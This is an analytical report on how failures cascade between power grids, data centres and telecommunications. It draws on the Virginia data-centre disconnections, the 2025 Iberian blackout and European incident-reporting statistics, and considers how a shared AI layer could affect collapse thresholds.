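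There are also few cases. Even if the three cloud and network outages of 2025 and the two AI outages of July and September 2026 are a fair sample, and none of them disabled physical infrastructure, the chance that the next outage would do so could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

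## Power failures and data-centre disconnections

The cloud and software outages started inside the hub. Failures that start in the power grid show whether disruption can spread to communications and computing, and then back to the grid.

Most of the evidence on data centres comes from Northern Virginia because so many of them share one part of the grid there. Blackwell (2026), who directs the data-centre business of the local utility, Dominion Energy, puts their demand at 4,000 megawatts (MW) at the 2025 peak. Blackwell also says Virginia's data-centre market is larger than the next five US markets combined. Dominion's territory is part of PJM's much larger grid, which was carrying about 100,000 MW on the morning of its largest data-centre disconnection.

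### How a short fault becomes a surplus

When a power line short-circuits, voltage drops across the surrounding area until protective switches disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Data centres react faster. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by the North American reliability regulator NERC, explains that each site's uninterruptible power supply takes over as soon as it detects the dip. The computers keep running, but the site stops drawing power from the grid.

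How soon a data centre returns to grid power depends on its equipment. Sites with battery systems usually return once the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch those sites back by hand. Some data centres also count voltage dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they move to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them.

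When data centres disconnect, the power stations are still producing as much as before. The surplus makes their generators speed up, which raises the grid's frequency above 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because the lines are carrying less power. A local loss of demand barely changes the frequency, which is nearly the same across the eastern grid, but losing a dense cluster of data centres can change the local voltage considerably.

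### Virginia, July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Dominion's area. Automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, but the fault was still there, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each time, voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal for about a twentieth of a second.

About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. NERC found that the customers' own equipment had disconnected all of this load. Most of the lasting loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, when the counters reached three. Those sites stayed off the grid for hours. If the switches had stopped after their first attempt, there would have been only two dips, and counters with the typical setting would not have acted.

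Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, less than a tenth of a per cent above normal. Voltage reached 7 per cent above nominal, and operators had to lower it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC judged that neither rise threatened reliability.

POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by AWS electrical engineer Shalin Savalia, attributes the simultaneous disconnections to designs that companies had copied from one campus to the next. This was a common-mode event because the sites shared settings and experienced the same voltage dip. The shared flaw was in the electrical equipment rather than the software.

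### Virginia, July 2026

The same area lost about 1,500 MW again on 17 February 2025. A much larger event followed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service. The protective equipment worked as intended, with no stuck breakers, according to PJM (2026).

This time the data centres disconnected in two waves. The first removed 2,970 MW of demand, which raised the voltage and caused a further 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a loss of 3.8 per cent. (The two waves add up to more than the net loss, so some sites may have reconnected before others disconnected.) Operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC allows.

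Blackwell's figure suggests that roughly three quarters of the cluster's demand disconnected at once, even if that demand had grown by a quarter since the 2025 peak.

The second wave is the best evidence here of a feedback loop between power and computing. A grid fault caused data centres to disconnect, which disturbed the grid and caused more data centres to disconnect. The second wave was only 37 per cent as large as the first. If every later wave had shrunk in the same proportion, a third would have been about 400 MW and the total would have levelled off near 4,700 MW, but PJM describes only two waves.

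That ratio would change in a larger event, because each site stays connected until the voltage crosses its limit and then disconnects entirely. As clusters grow, the first wave of disconnections will raise the voltage further unless the grid can absorb the change, and more sites may reach their limits. Once each wave is larger than the last, the cascade continues until something else stops it.

A percolation model would miss this event. It counts a data centre running on its own generators as a working node, so it would show only one failed line. The disturbance returned to the grid through a change in load, and no substation had lost an instruction it needed. Losing 3,000 MW of demand can also help a grid that is short of power, although it harms one with high voltage. In the model's equations, losing a supporting data centre can never help.

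### Rules for staying connected

The July 2026 event was the largest of many. NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW, according to a report cited by POWER Magazine. Cryptocurrency mines also shed load during faults that the grid clears normally, as NERC (2026) described in a separate January review.

Regulators were already acting before the July event. NERC had issued an alert in May 2026 listing essential actions on computing loads, with responses due by 3 August. Texas had approved a rule on riding through disturbances, effective 1 August. On 16 July, six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year.

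These first standards will not specify how deep or how long a dip a data centre must withstand. PJM expects NERC to set those limits in 2027. PJM (2026) has since asked FERC to approve its own rules, in a proposal filed on 16 November that is meant to keep large computing sites connected during disturbances. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC submitted a separate proposal the same month. NERC's draft criteria would also cover sites much smaller than the largest, applying to connections of 20 MW or more at 60 kilovolts or above if the site has at least 1 MW of computing.

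PJM has dealt with a similar problem before. Many wind and solar plants used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of how their owners had set the electronics. PJM and its members agreed voluntary guidelines for these plants in 2019, and Savalia notes that such plants eventually became subject to mandatory standards.

Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while a voltage dip that reaches the servers can be very expensive, so owners choose cautious settings. A ride-through rule, which requires data centres to stay connected during disturbances, lets those disturbances reach further into the building and so moves some of the risk from the grid to the hub. This engineering point holds even though Savalia, an AWS engineer, has an obvious interest in how regulators write the rules and concedes that some existing sites cannot comply.

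Grid planners also need to know how each site will respond to a voltage dip. When they are unsure of a site's real settings, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, advises them to assume that the site disconnects if voltage stays below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it does not reconnect during the simulation. This assumption is cautious, but it would give the wrong sequence of events for July 2024. All six dips were deeper and longer than the threshold, so the simulation would have removed every affected site at the first dip, whereas most of the lasting loss came at the third.

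### The Iberian blackout

The Virginia grid kept working after the data centres disconnected, but on 28 April 2025 the grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls this the most severe blackout on the European system in more than 20 years and the first caused by rising voltage in its report *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

A grid's voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, and voltage rises unless something absorbs it. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), several weaknesses combined that day. Some conventional power stations did not control voltage as the rules required. Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Operators had to connect voltage-lowering equipment by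 hand, and about 42 per cent of its capacity was unconnected at 12:32. Spain also allowed voltages close to the level at which generators disconnect.

The end came within 33 seconds of the first large disconnection. The last time in the table is from the Spanish government's inquiry.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
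| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | Voltage reaches zero |

Each group of generators that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and reduced the load on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more generators to disconnect. The waves of disconnections grew, unlike those in Virginia. Automatic systems then cut off customers, the standard remedy for a shortage of generation. This could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines further, just as the data-centre disconnections did in Virginia.

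The Spanish inquiry found no sign of a cyberattack in the organisations it examined. The cascade occurred within the power system and disrupted other infrastructures.

### What stopped and what kept going

*El País*, quoted by Carbon Brief, reported that the power cut paralysed telecommunications, roads, railway stations, airports and shops. The Spanish markets regulator, CNMC, explains some of the mechanisms in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026). Petrol stations need electricity for their pumps and payment systems, so only those with their own backup power could sell fuel. Refineries shut down, many terminals could not load or unload fuel, and halted trains and congested roads delayed deliveries.

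CNMC also reports that communications failures disrupted electronic payments and the control centres that coordinate fuel supplies. Equipment without backup power would have stopped at once, and battery-backed equipment would have stopped as its batteries ran down. CNMC wants networks to maintain coverage for longer so that payments and control centres keep working during the next blackout, which suggests that backup power ran out too early in at least some places.

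Shreedhar and colleagues found that eight data-centre operators kept their Iberian sites running during the power failure. Backup power kept the computers on, but many of the people and machines that normally used them had lost power or a connection. An AI control layer in the same buildings could have kept producing decisions for substations it could not reach.

Nearly all hospital generators also worked. A few started late or failed temporarily, and emergency services helped to solve some early problems with fuel deliveries. Spain holds at least 92 days of fuel stocks, so there was no fuel shortage. However, CNMC warns that a longer blackout could have kept those stocks from reaching customers, because some sites in the supply chain had no generators or only a limited reserve. Backup power is therefore part of a dependency loop, since generators need fuel from terminals that themselves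 need electricity.

### How power came back

Operators rebuilt the Spanish grid from separately powered sections. Voltage arrived from France at 12:44 and from Morocco at 13:04, and some hydroelectric plants started without outside help. The first customers, in Irún near the French border, regained power at 13:07. About half of Spain's demand was back by 23:32. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that every substation on the transmission grid was live by 04:00 the next day and that 99.95 per cent of demand had returned by 07:00. The sixteen hours usually given for the Spanish blackout cover the time until the transmission grid was live, and some customers waited longer.

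The Spanish government's inquiry concluded that communications problems delayed restoration. It found that several distribution companies could not operate some of their substations remotely, even after voltage had returned and they had permission to reconnect customers, so they had to send crews. Control centres also had difficulty reaching crews in the field, and in some cases the national control centre had difficulty reaching the distributors' control centres.

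According to CNMC, the blackout disrupted telecommunications, and telecommunications problems between the companies responsible for the grid then made it harder to restore power. As reportedly happened in Italy in 2003, these problems prolonged the blackout but did not widen it, which fits recovery coupling.

The strength of this coupling is hard to judge because neither Spanish report estimates how many hours it added, and other problems also slowed the work. Several power stations that were supposed to start without outside supply could not do so stably. Crews could still drive to substations and operate them by hand, so repairs slowed but did not stop. Spain was therefore far from a deadlock in which neither of two networks can be restored before the other.

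Power restoration and mobile networks may depend on each other most in rural areas. The Spanish inquiry notes that sparsely populated areas have more substations to restore for the same demand, and they are further apart. A draft decree would require mobile networks to keep working for a set number of hours for a large share of the population. CNMC points out that a population-based target could leave no backup in rural areas, where crews have the furthest to drive and most need a working phone. The decree would also give essential telecommunications sites priority when power returns, and CNMC wants to extend that priority to smaller operators.

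Data centres would further complicate a restart. Operators have to match generation and demand in small steps, and the first load in Irún was only 31 MW, not much more than the smallest connection that NERC's draft criteria would cover. If large sites reconnected automatically as soon as they detected voltage, they could overload a newly restarted island. NERC wants operators to agree reconnection rates with large customers in advance. A data centre with plenty of fuel could help by staying on its generators until the grid is strong enough.

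### Links in the loop

| Link | What happened | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to computing | Thousands of megawatts of data centres left the grid in Virginia; eight operators kept sites running in Iberia | Batteries and generators |
| Computing to power, through load | High voltage in Virginia drove off a second wave in 2026 | A smaller second wave, then action by operators |
| Power to communications | The Iberian blackout disrupted networks | Backup supply, in part |
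| Communications to power | Restoration in Spain took longer | Crews working on site |
| Computing to power, through lost decisions | Neither the Virginia events nor the Iberian blackout tested it | Unknown |

The loop equation does not describe what happened in Virginia. The data centres kept computing throughout because backup power broke the dependency links from power to computing. The equation would then predict no second round, yet there was one. Better batteries would not have prevented it, and some of the equipment that protected the computers caused the surplus. In the model's notation, the effective coupling q can be low even when the return path through load is strong.

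A shared AI layer could spread that disturbance further. If backup failed and the sites in one region stopped computing, a provider would try to move their work elsewhere. Idle chips in another region would start drawing power within seconds. The first region's grid would have a surplus while the second's faced a sudden increase in demand. Reserving more spare computing capacity in the second region would help protect the AI service, but it would also make a larger increase possible.

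## Records of how often failures cross between infrastructures

Measuring how often failures spread between sectors requires counts of ordinary incidents, including those that stayed within one sector. Famous blackouts and cloud outages can't show this rate, because they became famous by spreading.

### Counts from news reports

The most widely used counts come from researchers in the Netherlands, who used a database of serious infrastructure disruptions reported by news media worldwide. By June 2009 it held more than 4,500 events. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) analysed the European failures and found that fewer sectors caused cascades than many dependency models suggested. The media hardly ever reported two infrastructures disrupting each other.

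A year later, several of the same researchers used news reports again for *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011). They found that cascades were "not rare", but that most stopped quickly and followed a small number of one-way paths around energy and telecommunications.

*Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the media-based statistics. Most reported cascades start in energy or in information and communications technology, and failures rarely reach an infrastructure four or five steps down a chain. These two findings are the usual summary of this research, and they are accurate as a description of what the media reported.

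To estimate roughly how quickly such chains die out, suppose a cascade that has reached one other infrastructure has a fixed chance c of going each further step. Its chance of reaching a fourth step is then c³. If "rarely" means one cascade in twenty, c is about 0.37, and if it means one in a hundred, c is about 0.22.

A failure can spread to many services in a single step. In 2004, a broken pipe flooded a major telecommunications site in Rome and stopped its backup generators from starting. Stergiopoulos and colleagues list effects on six other services, including an airport, post offices, banks and the local power distributor. They count all six as direct effects, so the cascade was one step long.

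### Newer counts from regulators

Since January 2025, EU law has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major failures of their computer systems. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 of these failures. Third parties, which include technology suppliers, other financial firms and infrastructure providers, caused 29 per cent of them. Fewer than 18 per cent affected financial firms that dealt with the reporting firm, and about 8 per cent affected more than ten countries.

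Financial firms therefore seem to receive failures from outside more often than they pass them on, as the outer networks of a one-way star would. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that quick detection and containment may explain why so few incidents spread. However, the 18 per cent is only the share of incidents that spread, and a cascade's growth depends on the average number of further failures per incident. If each incident that spread had disabled ten other firms, that average would be 1.8, enough for a cascade to grow.

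The 29 per cent is also a share of reports rather than of separate failures. Many small banks use the same core systems, and every affected firm has to report, so one breakdown at a supplier can produce dozens of incident reports. If, for illustration, each third-party failure led to 20 reports and every other failure to one, the 981 or so third-party reports would come from about 49 failures, only 2 per cent of all separate failures. The 29 per cent is still the relevant figure for a bank that wants to know where its own incidents are likely to come from. Neither figure is enough to estimate how often a supplier's failure reaches its customers, because nobody has counted the supplier failures that customers did not notice.

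Telecoms regulators have kept records for longer. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, reports 188 significant incidents in 2024 and 1,930 since 2012. Third parties caused 65 of the 188, or 35 per cent, close to the share in finance. The trend is unclear because the report gives two figures for 2023, 52 and 38.

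Power failures have been a recurring cause of telecoms failures. In an early ENISA report summarised by SecurityWeek, they accounted for most third-party failures in telecoms. In Portugal, the regulator Anacom counted 87 incidents in 2025, most of which had external causes such as power cuts and natural events, according to Lisboeta News' *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026). That year was not typical because it included the Iberian blackout, but failures still pass from energy to telecoms, as van Eeten and colleagues described.

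### Two overlapping stars

The one-way paths out of energy and telecommunications resemble two overlapping stars, centred on those sectors, more than a dense web of loops. This structure would produce the short and sometimes wide cascades in the news data. An AI layer would depend on both sectors, so it would be exposed to failures where most reported cascades already begin.

The case against loops is weaker than the case for a star. Energy and telecoms, the two centres, depend on each other and so form a loop, which outage databases are poorly suited to detecting. In Spain in 2025, and reportedly in Italy in 2003, telecoms problems delayed the return of power. Because no new outage began, a database that counts outages would have no new entry. Stergiopoulos and colleagues call this an escalating failure, in which one disruption makes a separate one worse or longer, as distinct from a cascade.

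The Rome flood shows another way a loop can go unnoticed. The power distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network, but the list of effects doesn't include a power cut. The failure would have come back to the telecoms site only if the grid had also developed a fault while the distributor couldn't monitor it. Records of ordinary years will therefore contain few loops that close only under stress.

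The media database also stops in 2009, so it contains little about cloud computing, which may since have become a third centre. The newer figures can't show whether it has, because the European Supervisory Authorities group technology suppliers with other kinds of third party. None of these counts covers a shared AI layer that controls equipment in several sectors.

### What the records leave out

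News editors choose stories with visible effects. A substation fault that a hospital's generator covers for an hour is unlikely to be reported, while one that stops trains and card payments probably will be. Media data therefore undercount failures but overstate the share that cross into other sectors. This bias could most easily distort the finding that cascades are "not rare".

Mandatory reporting should help, but how much depends on where regulators set the threshold. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) used freedom-of-information requests to collect the incidents that British operators of essential services had to report in 2024. The energy sector in England, Wales and Scotland had reported none. The health department for England had received 54 reports, but only six met the legal threshold. Five of those were ransomware attacks. The sixth was a power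 cut, the only one that clearly came from another infrastructure.

The requests revealed 30 cybersecurity incidents across all sectors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled 89 incidents that it rated significant or highly significant in its 2024 reporting year. The two counts cover different organisations and slightly different periods, but the gap suggests that the reporting rules miss many incidents. Ali and Hicks also cite an estimate that only about 3 per cent of cyber incidents become public.

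Near misses are almost absent from the records. Of the 188 telecoms incidents, one was a near miss and two were losses of redundancy, such as the failure of one of two undersea cables. European regulators had agreed to concentrate on outages. An incident in which the last working backup held would be nearly as useful for estimating the risk of a cascade as one in which it failed.

The way analysts classify causes can hide a reported cascade. Naydenov and colleagues give the example of a storm that brings down power lines, after which a telecoms site's batteries run out. The root cause is classed as a natural phenomenon, and the power cut appears only among the detailed causes, although the failure passed from energy to telecoms. ENISA's public data list the sectors an incident affected, but not which one failed first or how many steps followed. AI is not a listed sector, so a failure of an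 AI layer would be hard to distinguish from other digital failures.

Common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several infrastructures, can also be mistaken for failures that spread from one to another. Klaver and Luiijf, in *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures*, list a vulnerability in widely used software as one possible cause. If a bank and a railway both stop on the same morning, a short news report may not show whether one brought down the other or both had installed the same faulty program.

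Adding national figures together also creates problems. Portugal's count for 2025 was 6 per cent higher than the year before, which puts its 2024 total at about 82. That would be 44 per cent of the 188 incidents in ENISA's European total, so the national and European reporting thresholds must be very different. In ENISA's cross-border data, only nine of the 30 countries listed had reported an incident that affected another country. Differences in reporting are a more likely explanation than a complete absence of cross-border failures in the other 21.

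CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), a blog post from an Austrian computer-security team, makes a similar criticism. ENISA's first eight years of data appear to come only from telecoms, and other sectors joined in 2020 under different rules. In 2025 malicious actions suddenly overtook malfunctions as the leading cause, and there was no explanation of whether attacks had increased or reporting had changed. The post concludes that the statistics are not "fit for decision making".

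The financial data omit about 15 per cent of the major incidents that firms notified in 2025. The European Supervisory Authorities excluded these incidents because they had no final report by the cut-off in February 2026. Some may turn out to be minor, but others may still be open because they were unusually complicated, and those are the ones most likely to involve several organisations.

### Estimating a collapse that has not happened

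Even a perfect record would be too short to measure the risk of a total collapse. Suppose that 13 years, the span of ENISA's telecoms data, pass without one. If collapses happen independently at a constant rate, this rules out only rates above about one every four years (0.23 a year) at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one a century would take about 300 years without a collapse. The thousands of small incidents in the record do not shorten that period unless they provide evidence about large ones.

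Large failures also dominate the totals. European telecoms users lost 2,731 million hours of service to faulty software changes in 2023, 70 per cent of all the hours lost that year. In 2024 the number of incidents rose by a fifth, but the total hours lost fell by more than half. Naydenov and colleagues think networks are probably becoming more resilient, but one or two fewer very large outages could produce the same fall.

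Some failures have causes that appear in no earlier record. In February 2025 a storage fault stopped the eurozone's main system for large payments for about ten hours. According to the European Supervisory Authorities, nobody had observed that hardware malfunction in similar systems anywhere in the world.

An abrupt threshold makes the problem worse because small failures give little indication of where the threshold is. The next table uses the fully coupled star of five networks with five links per node. The last column is a straight-line forecast based only on losses of up to 10 per cent of the hub.

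| Share of the hub that fails first | Share of each network still working | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 96% |
| 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% | 83% |
| 15% | 76% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 70% |
| 24% | 0% | 65% |

The forecast is only three percentage points too high when a fifth of the hub has failed. When 24 per cent has failed, it predicts that about two thirds of every network will still be working, but by then none of them works at all. An analyst with noisy data would have no reason to doubt the straight-line forecast before the collapse.

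The length of past cascades wouldn't give much warning either. In the percolation models, long cascades appear mainly near the threshold, so a star far from its threshold would produce mostly short ones, even if it were tightly coupled.

Van Eeten and colleagues argue that their findings undermine the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure. That follows if most of the expected harm comes from typical cascades, which operators already stop quickly, but not if most of it comes from a rare collapse, about which the news data contain almost no information.

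The threshold can also fall sharply while operators see only slightly worse everyday incidents. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the partly coupled star with four outer networks, a failure of 1 per cent of the hub would make each outer network lose about 0.9 per cent of its nodes instead of 0.5 per cent. The share of the hub that can fail before it collapses would drop by almost half, from 75 to 40 per cent.

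Regulators could still use these small incidents to estimate q and then calculate the threshold, because the loss in the outer networks relative to the loss in the hub depends on q. They would need to know how many customers a failed supplier had and how many of those customers stopped working. EU financial regulators already have a register of firms' technology contracts, and the European Supervisory Authorities plan to analyse it alongside the incident reports. If a supplier with 200 banks as customers failed for a day and 30 of them reported a major incident, q for that supplier would be at most about 0.15, assuming every bank that stopped had filed a report.
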